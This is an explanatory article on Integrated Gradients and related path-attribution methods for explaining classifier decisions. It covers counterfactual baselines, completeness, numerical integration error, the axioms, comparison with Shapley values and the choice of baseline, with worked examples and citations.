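# Integrated Gradients and latent-space attribution: which changes between two inputs moved a classifier's decision

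## Why comparing two inputs does not show what changed the decision

Integrated Gradients explains a neural network's output by taking two inputs that the network scores differently and dividing the difference in score among the input's features. In an image, for instance, each pixel receives a number meant to be its share of the difference. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) defined the method as adding up the network's gradients along the straight line between the two inputs. Some variants replace the straight line with a series of realistic images from a generative model, and others assign the shares to a network's internal features.

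In *Global Counterfactual Directions*, Sobieski and Biecek (2024) print a smiling face next to an edited copy. A smile classifier labels the original as smiling but gives the copy a smile probability of about zero. When they subtract one image from the other, they find changes to the hair clip, eyes and nose as well as the mouth, although only the mouth looks different. The mouth is the obvious candidate for what moved the score, but the two images don't show which changes moved it or how much each contributed. The eyes may have mattered too, since people narrow them when they smile. Even the hair clip could have mattered, if people with hair clips smiled more often in the classifier's training photographs.

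### Scores, baselines and codes

A classifier receives an image as a list of numbers. A colour image of 256 by 256 pixels has 196,608 of them, three per pixel. Here $x$ is the list and $f(x)$ is the score to be explained, a single number. The score can be the probability of "smiling", the logit (the value that the network computes before converting it to a probability), or the difference between two logits. With several classes, the probability of one can rise merely because the logits of the others fell. For this reason, Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013) used the raw class scores in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* when they searched for images that a network would score highly.

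The gradient of the score is another list of the same length. Its entry for pixel value $i$, written $\partial f/\partial x_i$, is the rate at which the score responds to a tiny change in that value while the others stay fixed. One backward pass through the network computes the whole list, so gradients take little compute.

An attribution is also a list with one number per feature, but its entries have a different meaning. Sundararajan and colleagues define $a_i$ as the contribution of $x_i$ to the prediction relative to a second input $x'$, the baseline. They argue for a baseline from the way people assign blame: whoever names a cause is implicitly comparing what happened with what would have happened in its absence. In the face example the edited copy plays the part of $x'$, and the quantity to divide up is

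$$f(x) - f(x') = a_1 + a_2 + \dots + a_n .$$

Each feature here is a single pixel value, so the hair clip's share is the sum of its pixels' shares. Researchers often check a list of attributions with a deletion test, which removes features in order of attribution and records how fast the score falls.

The edited face is a counterfactual edit, a realistic modification of an input that changes the classifier's decision. To find one, Sobieski and Biecek take a score that is positive for one class and negative for the other, and look for an image $\tilde{x}$ that makes

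$$f(\tilde{x}) + \lambda \, s(x, \tilde{x})$$

as small as possible. The term $s$ measures how different the two images look to a person, and the number $\lambda$ sets the price of looking different. The usual measure of success for an editing method is its flip rate, the percentage of images whose predicted class it succeeds in changing. A method with a flip rate of 100% would still leave open which part of each edit did the work. Counterfactual edits and baselines come from separate lines of research, but nothing prevents one image from being both, and *On the notion of missingness for path attribution explainability methods* (2025) simply puts the generated counterfactual into the Integrated Gradients formula where the baseline goes.

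Realistic edits are hard to make pixel by pixel, so most methods use a generator $G$, a model that turns a short code $z$ into an image $G(z)$. An encoder maps an image back to a code, and a generator paired with an encoder is called a decoder. The space of all codes is the latent space. The face example uses the model from *Diffusion Autoencoders* (Preechakul, Chatthee and colleagues, 2021), which splits the code in two. One part, a list of 512 numbers, holds the content of the picture, such as the person, the pose and the lighting. The other is as large as the image and stores small details such as how individual hairs lie. When two images differ in the 512 numbers, decoding the codes on a straight line between them gives a smooth morph from one picture to the other, including changes in head pose, background and facial attributes.

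An edit encodes the face, shifts the 512 numbers in some direction, leaves the fine detail unchanged and decodes the result. The decoder builds the entire image from the shifted code, so an edit to the smile can also change things away from the mouth, such as a hair clip.

Using a generator is worth the trouble because realistic inputs lie in a thin region of input space called the data manifold. Almost any random setting of 196,608 pixel values looks like static, and photographs of faces occupy a tiny part of what remains. Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, insist that a counterfactual stay on this manifold because a deep network's behaviour away from it is highly unpredictable. Off the manifold, a barely visible perturbation that looks like noise can flip the decision. A person inspecting the resulting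 image, called an adversarial example, learns nothing about the concepts the classifier relies on.

### The difference map

The simplest way to answer the question about the face is with a difference map, which shows $|x_i - x'_i|$ at every pixel. The map revealed the hair clip, and it records every change exactly, but it does not depend on the classifier $f$. Suppose one classifier uses only the mouth and another uses only the eyes, and both classify the original as "smiling" and the copy as "not smiling". The difference map is the same for both, even though the mouth changed the first classifier's decision and the eyes changed the second's.

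Although the classifier guides the search for the edit, the search can leave in changes that did nothing for the score. The loss penalises every visible change, so a thorough search should remove them, but actual searches are not that thorough. In the face example, the search moves the code along one fixed direction and chooses only how far to go, so it cannot keep the new mouth and restore the old hair clip. The generator also affects the edited image. *Generating Medical Image Counterfactuals using Causal Explanations* (2026) warns that it can be difficult to tell whether an edited image reflects the classifier's decision boundary, the generator's model of a plausible image, or an accident of the optimisation.

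Even with a perfectly understood classifier, the size of a change is a poor guide to its effect. Take an invented one with three features and a score that is a weighted sum of them:

| Feature | Value in $x$ minus value in $x'$ | Weight in $f$ | Contribution to $f(x) - f(x')$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mouth | 0.3 | 10 | 3.0 |
| Hair clip | 0.6 | 0 | 0 |
| Eyes | 0.2 | −2 | −0.4 |

The score differs by 2.6 between the two inputs. The difference map is brightest at the hair clip, which contributed nothing. The map also shows a modest change to the eyes, but it doesn't show that this change pushed the score back towards "smiling". The change to the mouth had to offset that effect.

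*Towards Fast and Disentangled Counterfactuals for Visual Foundation Models* (2026) includes a condition that would exclude edits of this kind. Besides being realistic and having realistic neighbours that also receive the new class, a faithful counterfactual should differ from the original in a direction perpendicular to the decision boundary. The cosine of the angle between the change and that perpendicular should therefore be close to 1 or −1. For the invented edit it is about 0.36, so most of the change runs parallel to the boundary and does not affect the score. The condition describes an edit without side effects well, but it is not much use as a test because, as the paper concedes, nobody can check it directly in high dimensions with an unknown manifold.

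A difference map can be enough when only one thing changed between the two inputs. Delzer and Bender trained a smile classifier on faces to which they had added a watermark, usually bolder on the smiling ones, and the classifier learned to use the watermark. They show two edits that change its decision from "not smiling" to "smiling". One reshapes the mouth into a smile, and the other leaves the mouth as it was and makes the watermark more opaque. In both cases the map shows what changed the decision, and the second is good evidence that the classifier relies on the watermark. If a single edit had changed both the mouth and the watermark, the map would have shown both, and a reader could not have told a sound classifier from one that relies on the watermark.

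Edits often alter several things at once, which makes it hard to tell which change moved the classifier's decision. In *Rethinking Visual Counterfactual Explanations Through Region Constraint*, Sobieski, Grzywaczewski and colleagues (2024) discuss a photograph of a jay that an editing method altered so that the classifier predicted a bulbul, another bird. The edit changed the head, the feathers, the texture of the branch and the copyright caption. They write that it is "close to impossible" to answer why the classifier now predicts a bulbul. They are also right to worry about confirmation bias, because a person who sees a changed beak and a changed caption will settle on the beak, which is how a person would tell the birds apart.

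In *Discriminative Attribution from Counterfactuals*, Eckstein, Jefferis and colleagues (2021) worked partly with biological images that a network can classify but human experts cannot. They used pairs of original and counterfactual images to see how the classes differ in the data. They treated which features the classifier relies on as a separate question that can't be answered without the classifier's response to the pair.

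### The gradient at the input

The gradient measures how the classifier responds to each feature. It would show that the hair clip in the invented example did not affect the decision, because a feature with zero weight has zero gradient. But the gradient at $x$ does not depend on the other input, whether that is a frowning copy or a black square, so it can be large at background pixels that the edit did not change.

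For a score that is a weighted sum, the gradient is the list of weights. Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues (2017), in *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks*, use such a sum to show how sensitivity differs from contribution. A model predicts a person's capital in ten years from two investments as $C = 1.05\,x_1 + 10\,x_2$. The gradient is 1.05 for the first investment and 10 for the second, so the next dollar would add more to the final capital if it went into the second. But if the person has put 100,000 dollars into the first and 1,000 into the second, the first accounts for 105,000 dollars of the final capital and the second for 10,000. Ancona and colleagues call the gradient a local attribution, because it describes infinitesimal changes around the input, and reserve "global" for methods that describe a feature's effect relative to a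 baseline. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) describes gradients as employing only "infinitesimal counterfactuals", which is a limitation when the change is as large as turning a smile into a straight mouth.

The natural repair is to multiply the gradient by the size of the change. *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity for Explanations* (2019) describes this multiplication as the step from a local explanation to a global one, an estimate of how far the function's value moves. Each feature then gets

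$$\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}(x) \times (x_i - x'_i),$$

which includes both the classifier and the baseline. For a weighted sum it is exactly right and reproduces the last column of the table above. For a deep network it is only as good as the straight-line approximation behind it. Simonyan and colleagues, who used the gradient to rank pixels, were explicit that it describes the score in the neighbourhood of one image, and an edited face with a different decision may well lie outside that neighbourhood.

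Sundararajan and colleagues give an example small enough to check by hand. Let the score depend on one number,

$$f(x) = 1 - \max(1 - x,\ 0),$$

with the input at $x = 2$ and the baseline at $x' = 0$. The score is 1 at the input and 0 at the baseline, and since there is only one feature, that feature must account for the whole difference. But the function climbs from 0 to 1 and is flat from there on. Its gradient at the input is zero, so the product is zero as well, and the only feature in the model appears to have had no effect.

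The same thing happens to confident classifiers. When the score is the probability $p$ of a smile, computed from a single logit, its gradient is the logit's gradient multiplied by $p(1-p)$, which is 0.25 at $p = 0.5$ and about 0.01 at $p = 0.99$. Pixels that raised the probability from 0.5 to 0.99 can therefore have almost no gradient at 0.99. Using the logit as the score removes this cause, but the outputs of units inside the network can flatten out in the same way.

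Using the slope at the baseline instead gives 1 × 2 = 2, twice the true effect. The score rises only in the first half of the interval, and the slopes at the two endpoints are not enough to establish this. Integrated Gradients accounts for the inputs in between by adding up the gradient at every point on the straight line from $x'$ to $x$.

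## How Integrated Gradients divides a change in score among features

For feature $i$, Sundararajan and colleagues define the attribution as

$$\mathrm{IG}_i = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}\bigl(x' + \alpha\,(x - x')\bigr)\,d\alpha .$$

As $\alpha$ goes from 0 to 1, the expression $x' + \alpha(x - x')$ moves in a straight line from the baseline to the input. At $\alpha = 0.3$, every pixel has moved 30% of the way from its baseline value to its input value, so for a pair of photographs the line is a cross-fade. Each blended image has its own gradient, and the integral averages the gradient for feature $i$ over the whole fade. The factor in front is the change in that feature from baseline to input. IG therefore still multiplies a slope by a change, but it uses the average slope along the line instead of the slope at the input.

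A feature with the same value in both inputs gets an attribution of zero, however the classifier uses it, because IG multiplies the feature's average gradient by the difference between its two values. When the score is a weighted sum of the features, the gradient is the same everywhere on the line between the inputs, so IG gives the same contributions as the table for the invented smile classifier.

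Averaging the slope makes a difference for the saturating function $f(x) = 1 - \max(0,\ 1 - x)$. Between the baseline 0 and the input 2, position $\alpha$ corresponds to $x = 2\alpha$. The slope is 1 on the first half of the line and 0 on the second half, so its average is 1/2. Multiplying this average by the change of 2 gives an attribution of 1, which is the whole difference in score. Using the slope at either endpoint instead did not give this result.

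### Why the attributions add up

That the answer came out right is no accident of the example. Write $h(\alpha) = f(x' + \alpha(x - x'))$ for the score at position $\alpha$. When $\alpha$ grows by a tiny amount, each feature moves by its own total change times that amount, and the score moves by the sum of each feature's slope times its movement. This is the chain rule:

$$h'(\alpha) = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}\bigl(x' + \alpha(x - x')\bigr)\,(x_i - x'_i).$$

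Now integrate both sides from 0 to 1. By the fundamental theorem of calculus, the left side becomes $h(1) - h(0)$, which is $f(x) - f(x')$. On the right, the integral of the sum is the sum of the integrals, and each of these is one $\mathrm{IG}_i$. Hence

$$\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathrm{IG}_i = f(x) - f(x'),$$

which is the property called completeness.

Nothing in the proof requires a straight line. Let $\gamma(t)$ be any path that starts at $\gamma(0) = x'$ and ends at $\gamma(1) = x$. The path integral attribution of feature $i$ is

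$$A_i^{\gamma} = \int_0^1 \frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}\bigl(\gamma(t)\bigr)\,\gamma_i'(t)\,dt ,$$

where $\gamma_i'(t)$ is the speed at which feature $i$ is changing at moment $t$. On the straight line this speed is constant at $x_i - x'_i$, so it moves out of the integral and leaves the IG formula.

All paths between the same two inputs give the same total, but they can divide it differently. Lerma and Lucas (2021), in *Symmetry-Preserving Paths in Integrated Gradients*, show this with $f = x_1 x_2$ between $(0,0)$ and $(1,1)$. When the path is drawn in the unit square, the first feature's share is the area under it and the second feature's share is the area above it. The straight diagonal gives each feature half. A path that raises $x_1$ fully before raising $x_2$ runs along the bottom edge and up the side, so it gives the first feature nothing and the second feature everything. Both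 paths satisfy completeness, so completeness can't determine which one to use.

The proof also needs a condition on the score $f$, which the 2017 paper stated too loosely. Sundararajan and colleagues assume that the score is continuous and differentiable almost everywhere. Lerma and Lucas object that Cantor's staircase meets this condition, yet it climbs from 0 to 1 with a slope of zero almost everywhere, so integrating its slope gives 0 instead of 1. They require instead that the score be Lipschitz continuous, meaning that it never changes by more than a fixed multiple of the change in the input, and that it be differentiable at almost every point of the path.

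Even a tiny network can break the requirement about the path. For $f = \max(x_1, x_2)$ between $(0,0)$ and $(1,1)$, the whole line lies on the crease $x_1 = x_2$, where the partial derivatives do not exist. Software returns a conventional value there, so the attributions depend on the convention. If the input is $(1.01, 1)$, the first feature gets the entire 1.01, and if it is $(1, 1.01)$, the second feature gets it. *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method* (Lundstrom, Huang and Razaviyayn, 2022) shows in general that IG can be hypersensitive to the input when the network contains maximum functions or ReLUs (the function $\max(0, z)$, which most image networks apply at every layer). An exact tie along a whole line must be very rare with photographs, so near-ties are a better reason not to read much into how IG divides credit between two neighbouring pixels.

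### Computing the integral

No closed formula exists for the integral of an ordinary deep network, so software evaluates the gradient at $m$ points and averages:

$$\mathrm{IG}_i \approx (x_i - x'_i)\,\frac{1}{m}\sum_{k=1}^{m} \frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}\Bigl(x' + \frac{k}{m}(x - x')\Bigr).$$

This is a right-hand sum, because each point sits at the end of its step. For the saturating function with $m = 5$, the points are 0.4, 0.8, 1.2, 1.6 and 2. The slopes there are 1, 1, 0, 0 and 0, so the estimate is $2 \times 2/5 = 0.8$. With $m = 300$, 149 points fall below the kink at $x = 1$ and one falls exactly on it, where software usually takes the slope to be 0. The estimate is $2 \times 149/300$, or about 0.993. Adding points does not always improve the estimate. Six points give about 0.67, which is worse than the 0.8 from five, because one of them falls on the kink.

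By completeness, the attributions should add up to $f(x) - f(x')$, which developers can check by running the classifier on both inputs. The completeness gap is the amount by which the sum misses this difference. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 steps usually brought the sum within 5%, though they needed 100 to 1,000 for a translation network. They advise developers to check the sum and add steps if it is further off.

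Later measurements suggest that the lower end of that range is much too low for image classifiers. In *Riemann Sum Optimization for Accurate Integrated Gradients Computation*, Swain and Singhi (2024) measured the gap for InceptionV3, a widely used image classifier, on about 40,000 photographs that it classifies correctly. The table gives the gap as a percentage of the difference in score, first for evenly spaced points and then for points whose positions they optimised.

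| Number of points | Gap, evenly spaced | Gap, optimised positions |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 70.8% | 40.4% |
| 32 | 37.4% | 22.3% |
| 64 | 16.6% | 12.3% |
| 128 | 6.6% | 6.5% |

With 32 evenly spaced points, the sum of the attributions differs from the change in score by more than a third of that change on average, and someone who never checks the sum won't notice. Even 128 points don't bring the error within the 5% target.

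The optimised positions follow from a simple bound on the error. Within one step, the error grows with the square of the step's length and with the rate at which the gradient is changing, so points should be closer together where the gradient changes fast. Swain and Singhi measured that rate on 200 photographs and used the resulting positions for all the others. On a line that starts from a black image, the gradient changes fastest at about $\alpha = 0.1$, where the picture becomes bright enough for the network to detect something in it. The better placement removes over 40% of the gap with 16 points, but makes almost no difference with 128. A line between a face and its edited copy doesn't pass through dark images, so positions tuned on black baselines would probably be wrong for it.

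A small gap does not guarantee accurate attributions. Swain and Singhi point out that errors of opposite sign cancel in the sum, so the gap is only a lower bound on the true error. For example, let $s$ be the saturating function and take the invented score $f(x_1, x_2) = s(x_1) - s(x_2)$ between $(0,0)$ and $(2,2)$. The correct attributions are 1 and −1. Five right-hand points give 0.8 and −0.8, so each is a fifth too small in magnitude, but the gap is exactly zero.

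Comparing the attributions at different step counts reveals such errors. *Revealing Pathway Interactions in Network Computations with Complete Path Contribution* (2026) reports both checks for a method that divides the score among routes through a network instead of among pixels. On 1,012 images of the digit 3, the completeness error started below 1% of the change in output, and the highest-ranked routes at 64 steps overlapped by more than 0.9 with those at 512 steps for the vast majority of images. With only 8 steps, every route's contribution came out as exactly zero for 179 images, and the paper excludes those images at that step count.

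Language models tend to need more steps. *Self-Critique and Refinement for Faithful Natural Language Explanations* (2025) tried nine settings between 100 and 1,500 steps. The gap stabilized at around 500 steps for the Falcon, Llama and Mistral models, but was more erratic for Qwen, so the paper used 1,000 there. The number can also differ between baselines. *XU-RS* (2026), which explains a language model's answers relative to 128 reference prompts, used 512 points for 123 of them and 2,048 for the other five. This took 73,216 gradient evaluations, compared with the 262,144 needed to use 2,048 points for every reference.

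If the gradient varies smoothly along the line, moving each point to the middle of its step makes the average more accurate without adding points. Let $u(\alpha)$ be a feature's gradient along the line. *Attributing Emergence in Million-Agent Systems* (2026) gives the standard bound on the error of the average for $m$ points, $\max|u''| / (24m^2)$, so ten times as many points cut the bound to a hundredth. In a simulation with 10,000 agents and a known exact answer, the relative error fell from 0.4% with 5 points to about one part in a million with 300. The bound does not apply when the gradient jumps, as it does in a ReLU network and in the saturating function at $x = 1$.

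One can also design a network for which the sum is exact. Feng, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *A Polynomial Architecture-Attribution Co-Design Framework for Exact Aumann-Shapley Attribution in GNNs*, built one for graph data from squares, products and sums, so that its score is a polynomial. They then used Gauss–Legendre quadrature, a rule that chooses both the positions and the weights of the points and integrates polynomials exactly given enough points. With three of their blocks, the score has degree at most 8, the gradient has degree at most 7, and four points suffice. This works for a logit but not for a probability, and it doesn't help with a classifier already trained with ReLUs. Sotoudeh and Thakur published an exact method for piecewise-linear networks in 2019. Swain and Singhi put the number of gradient computations it needs at about 14,000 per image for large models, so few people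 will want to use it when a few hundred steps come close.

### The axioms

Sundararajan and colleagues argued from axioms because, in every experiment they could think of, a poor result might come from the attribution method, a badly behaved network or the unnatural images used in the experiment. So they wrote down properties that any reasonable method should have, including completeness.

Sensitivity requires that if two inputs differ in exactly one feature and have different scores, that feature gets a non-zero attribution. The gradient at the input fails this requirement on the saturating function. IG meets it because unchanged features get zero attribution, so the changed feature gets the whole difference in score. The 2017 paper says that completeness alone implies sensitivity, but Lundstrom and colleagues point out that the argument works only for monotone paths, on which each feature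 moves in one direction or stays fixed. On a non-monotone path, a feature that has the same value in both inputs can leave that value and return to it, and get some of the attribution along the way.

Implementation invariance means that two networks with the same score on every input get the same attributions, however differently they compute it. The paper's example is the pair

$$\max\bigl(0,\ \max(0, x_1) - 1 - \max(0, x_2)\bigr) \quad\text{and}\quad \max\bigl(0,\ \max(0, x_1 - 1) - \max(0, x_2)\bigr).$$

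The two formulas give the same output for every input. For the input $(3, 1)$ and the baseline $(0, 0)$, IG gives 1.5 and −0.5 for both networks. DeepLIFT and layer-wise relevance propagation, two methods that pass the score back through the network layer by layer, give different attributions for the two networks because they replace gradients with finite differences, for which the chain rule does not hold.

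Linearity requires that if a score is a weighted sum of two other scores, its attributions are the same weighted sum of their attributions. This is useful when the score is a difference between two logits, such as "smiling" minus "not smiling", because we can subtract the second logit's attributions from the first's.

Under the dummy property, IG gives an attribution of zero to any feature that the classifier never uses. So if the classifier ignores the hair clip, IG attributes none of the change in score to it.

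Symmetry requires two features to get equal attributions if swapping them never changes the score and they have equal values in the input and equal values in the baseline. For example, if a score depends only on $x_1 + x_2$ and both features go from 0 to 1, each should get half of the change in score.

### Cost sharing and Shapley values

Aumann and Shapley developed the IG formula in *Values of Non-Atomic Games* (1974), and economists have used it to divide the cost of a shared facility among its customers. Let $x$ list the customers' demands and let $f(x)$ be the cost of meeting them. Suppose all demands grow in proportion from zero to their full size. For each unit they demand, a customer pays the extra cost of one more such unit, averaged over that growth. Each customer's total charge equals the IG attribution for their demand with a baseline of zero.

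The better-known Shapley value is based on changing features one at a time, in some order, from their baseline values to their values in the input. A feature's Shapley value is the change in score when that feature is changed, averaged over all possible orders. Shapley values also satisfy the axioms above, but they can differ sharply from IG's attributions.

Sundararajan and colleagues use $f = \min(x_1, x_2)$ with the baseline $(0,0)$ and the input $(1,3)$, so the score rises from 0 to 1. On the straight line between these points, $x_2$ is always three times $x_1$, so the minimum is always $x_1$. The slope with respect to $x_2$ is therefore zero throughout, and IG gives $(1, 0)$. The Shapley value averages over the two orders in which the features can change. In either order, the score stays at 0 until the second feature changes, so that feature gets the whole increase of 1. Averaging the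 two orders gives each feature one half.

The paper calls a preference between the two answers "somewhat subjective", which understates how much they disagree. The score would have stayed at 0 if $x_2$ had, so the change in $x_2$ was necessary, yet IG gives it no credit. For an edited face, a zero from IG therefore does not show that one could undo the change and keep the new score. The dummy property guarantees only that unused features get zero, so the classifier may still use a feature that gets zero. The Shapley value, on the other hand, gives $x_2$ as much credit as $x_1$, even though raising $x_2$ from 1 to 3 did not change the score.

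Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023), in *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method*, give an example that favours IG. In it, $f = x_1^{100}\,x_2$ and both features go from 0 to 2. The Shapley value again gives each feature half of the change. IG divides the change in proportion to the exponents, so $x_1$ gets 100/101 and $x_2$ gets 1/101. They call the equal split naive, but it is sensible for someone who wants to know what happens when one feature returns to its baseline value, since resetting either feature brings the score to zero.

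In practice, the choice of method often depends on how much computation it needs. A picture of 100 by 100 pixels has 10,000 features, and the number of orders in which they can be switched from the baseline to the input is the factorial of 10,000. Sampling a few orders helps, but each one takes 10,000 runs of the network, and the intermediate images are patchworks of pixels from the input and the baseline. IG computes one gradient for each step along its path.

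But IG requires changes that can happen gradually. *Attributing Differences Between Forecast Runs to Input Changes* (2026), which concerns banks' loss forecasts, lists changes that can't happen gradually, such as a new version of the model or a judgement that a committee either made or didn't. Rules that sort loans into buckets are also a problem, because their slope is zero almost everywhere. The paper recommends keeping Shapley values for such cases and possibly combining them with IG for the rest. Pixel values can change gradually, so images don't have this problem.

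### Is Integrated Gradients the only method that satisfies the axioms?

The 2017 paper claimed that Integrated Gradients is the only method that satisfies a certain set of axioms, at least among methods that use a single path, and this claim did much to build the method's reputation. Sundararajan and colleagues first asserted that path integral attributions are the only attributions that satisfy implementation invariance, linearity, completeness and the dummy property. They then asserted that the straight line is the only path that preserves symmetry. Both assertions are false as stated.

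For the assertion about path integrals, they relied on a theorem about cost sharing that Eric Friedman published in 2004. The theorem assumes that meeting more demand never makes a project cheaper and that no customer gets a negative bill. Lundstrom and colleagues noticed that classifiers can violate both assumptions, because a score can fall as a feature grows and attributions can be negative. The theorem also concerns monotone paths, on which no feature reverses direction, and averages over several of them. Without its assumptions, paths that do reverse direction are no longer ruled out.

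Their counterexample uses $f = x_1 x_2$, with the baseline $(0,0)$ and the input $(1,0)$. The score and the second feature are both 0 at each end. The path goes from $(0,0)$ to $(0,1)$, then to $(1,1)$, then to $(1,0)$. The score stays at 0 on the first segment because $x_1$ is 0. It rises by 1 on the second, where only $x_1$ changes, and falls by 1 on the third, where only $x_2$ changes. The attributions are therefore $(1, -1)$. They add up to zero, as completeness requires, and the method also meets the other three conditions. No average over monotone paths could produce these attributions, because features only increase along a monotone path from $(0,0)$ to $(1,0)$, and increasing either feature there never lowers the score.

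To exclude such methods, Lundstrom and colleagues add a condition called non-decreasing positivity. If moving features from their baseline values towards their input values never lowers the score, no feature may get a negative attribution. With this condition, Friedman's result carries over to smooth scores, and to ReLU networks as long as the paths do not run along creases. The remaining methods, which include IG and the Shapley value, are the averages of path integral attributions over monotone paths. Lundstrom and colleagues leave open whether every method without the extra condition is an average over paths of some kind, including paths that are not monotone.

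The trouble with the symmetry argument is that the axiom applies only when two features have equal values in the input and equal values in the baseline. A method can use the straight line in those cases, bend the path in all others, and still satisfy it. Lerma and Lucas gave such a path in 2021. They describe theirs as monotone, which isn't always true: between $(0,0)$ and $(1,3)$ the first feature starts by moving backwards. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn have a simpler one that is monotone:

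$$\gamma_i(t) = x'_i + (x_i - x'_i)\,t^{(x_i - x'_i)^2}.$$

On the bent path, features that change by the same amount move in step, but a feature that changes by less covers most of its distance earlier. For example, the score $f = x_1 x_2$ rises by 0.5 between $(0,0)$ and $(1, 0.5)$. IG gives each feature 0.25, while the bent path gives 0.4 to the first and 0.1 to the second. *Guided Integrated Gradients* (2021) proves that its path, which adapts to the network, also preserves symmetry, so not all the exceptions are contrived.

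Lerma and Lucas would keep the straight line unless there is a justification for replacing it, since they regard it as the simplest path that works. That seems right, but simplicity is a much weaker argument for using it than uniqueness.

In 2023 Lundstrom and Razaviyayn found conditions under which IG is indeed the only method. The set of conditions closest to the original claim adds affine scale invariance, which means that attributions do not depend on units. A model that takes a temperature in Fahrenheit and the same model adapted to Celsius must give the temperature the same share. Similarly, attributions for an image should be the same whether pixel values run from 0 to 1 or from 0 to 255. Among methods that use one monotone path, only IG has both this property and symmetry.

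The proof starts by rescaling every feature so that the baseline is all zeros and the input all ones. Any two features now have equal values at both ends, so the symmetry axiom applies to every pair, and all the features must move in step along a straight line. Undoing the rescaling stretches the line but leaves it straight. The bent path above fails the test because its exponents change with the units.

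Their other results single out IG among all attribution methods without assuming a path, but each relies on a more specialised condition. Proportionality requires that if the score depends only on the sum of the features and the baseline is zero, each feature's share is proportional to its value. Combined with linearity, completeness, affine scale invariance and non-decreasing positivity, this leaves only IG. Symmetric monotonicity compares two features, which may belong to different scores. If the first score's slope in the first feature is everywhere at least as large as the second score's slope in the second feature, the first feature's attribution per unit of change must be at least as large as the second's. For smooth scores, IG is the only method that satisfies this condition along with completeness, linearity and the dummy property. For ReLU networks, the result also needs non-decreasing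 positivity, or a version of symmetric monotonicity stated without derivatives. The last result requires a method to divide every product like $x_1^{100}\,x_2$ among its features according to their exponents. Together with a continuity condition, this leaves only IG among methods for smooth scores.

So the uniqueness claim holds once repaired, but it supports IG only to the extent that its conditions are reasonable. Proportionality is natural when investors pool their money, because every dollar contributes equally. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn admit that it seems less natural for machine learning, and it is hard to say why a bright pixel should get more credit than a dim one just for being bright. They also think it unlikely that a single best attribution method exists, because no cost-sharing method can have all the desirable properties. In their view, the special conditions behind the uniqueness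 claim indicate when IG is preferable.

The axioms don't rule out all artifacts of the attribution method, although *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (2017) concluded that they do. The Shapley value also satisfies the axioms, but on $\min(x_1, x_2)$ it differs from Integrated Gradients on whether $x_2$ contributed at all. The axioms also don't require the blended images on the line to resemble the classifier's training data. And the theorems hold for every baseline, so comparing a face with a black square and comparing it with its edited copy give two different lists of attributions, both of which satisfy the axioms.

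## What the choice of baseline asks

Changing the baseline changes the total that IG divides among the pixels. Suppose the classifier gives the smiling face a logit of 6, a black square 0 and the edited copy −2. With the black square as the baseline, IG divides 6 points among everything visible in the photograph, so the cheeks and the background may get shares along with the mouth. With the edited copy as the baseline, it divides 8 points among only the pixels that the edit changed. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a taxonomy of attribution methods, describes choosing a baseline as deciding what counts as the "absence" of a feature. The absence of a smile could mean black pixels where the mouth was, a blur, or a straight mouth.

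| Baseline | Question that the attributions answer |
|---|---|
| Black image | How did the visible pixels produce the score, starting from darkness? |
| Blurred copy of the input | What did the fine detail add? |
| Random noise | What does the picture add to noise? |
| Many training examples, averaged | Why does this input score differently from the training examples on average? |
| Realistic member of another class | Which differences from that image account for the change in score? |

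### Baselines that stand for missing information

Sundararajan and colleagues recommend a baseline with a score near zero, because the attributions then add up to roughly the input's own score and can be interpreted without reference to the baseline. They also want the baseline to contain no signal. A slightly perturbed picture of a microscope can have a score of zero for "elephant", but if it were the baseline, the attributions might include artifacts of that picture. A black image and a noise image both meet these conditions for most image classifiers, though they expect black to give cleaner pictures of edges.

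When the baseline is a black image, the factor $x_i - x'_i$ in the IG formula is zero for every black pixel, so IG gives those pixels no credit. *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* (Sturmfels, Lundberg and Lee, 2020) shows a photograph of a killer whale in which the black parts of the animal get none. It also describes a hypothetical patient with a blood sugar level of 0, which would be fatal, yet IG with a baseline of zeros gives that reading no share of the predicted risk. Nearly black pixels get little credit too, as *Understanding Integrated Gradients with SmoothTaylor for Deep Neural Network Attribution* (2020) points out, and choosing another uniform colour only moves the problem to pixels of that colour.

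Sturmfels and colleagues compare several ways around this. One is to set every pixel to the valid value farthest from its value in the input. No pixel then matches its baseline, but the baseline still shows the object's outline, so it represents missing information poorly. Blurring the input removes information in a way that people find natural. However, a pixel in a clear sky looks much like its neighbours and barely changes, so the method favours edges and texture. Random noise avoids this bias, but some of its pixels will happen to match the input and get almost no credit. Averaging over several draws of noise fixes that, though a classifier trained on photographs may still respond to noise in arbitrary ways because it is unfamiliar.

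All of these baselines look uninformative to a person but can still be informative to the classifier. Tan (2022), in *Maximum Entropy Baseline for Integrated Gradients*, gives the example of a classifier that distinguishes black images from white ones. Tan instead searches for the input at which the predicted class probabilities are as even as possible. Morasso, Dolci and colleagues (2025), in *Guidelines For The Choice Of The Baseline in XAI Attribution Methods*, similarly require the baseline to lie on the decision boundary, so that the attributions explain what moved the input to its side of the boundary. The boundary contains many points, so their algorithm picks one for each input. They tested it only on synthetic data, so it is unclear how well it would work for photographs.

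### Zero is not always black

Kindermans, Hooker and colleagues (2017), in *The (Un)reliability of saliency methods*, built two networks that classify handwritten digits identically. The first receives pixel values between 0 and 1, and the second receives the values shifted to between −1 and 0. They adjusted the second network's first layer to cancel the shift. IG with a baseline of zeros still gave different attributions for the two networks. Kindermans and colleagues argue that a reliable method should not react to a shift that doesn't affect the predictions.

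A zero baseline means black for the first network and white for the second, so IG was comparing the digit with two different pictures. The attributions agreed when the baseline was instead the lowest pixel value, which is black in both encodings. This rule failed too when a checkerboard was added to every image and cancelled in the first layer. The old black image had become a checkerboard, but the rule still produced a uniform baseline, so the checkerboard appeared in the attributions. When the added pattern was a hand-drawn cat, the attributions for a digit showed a cat.

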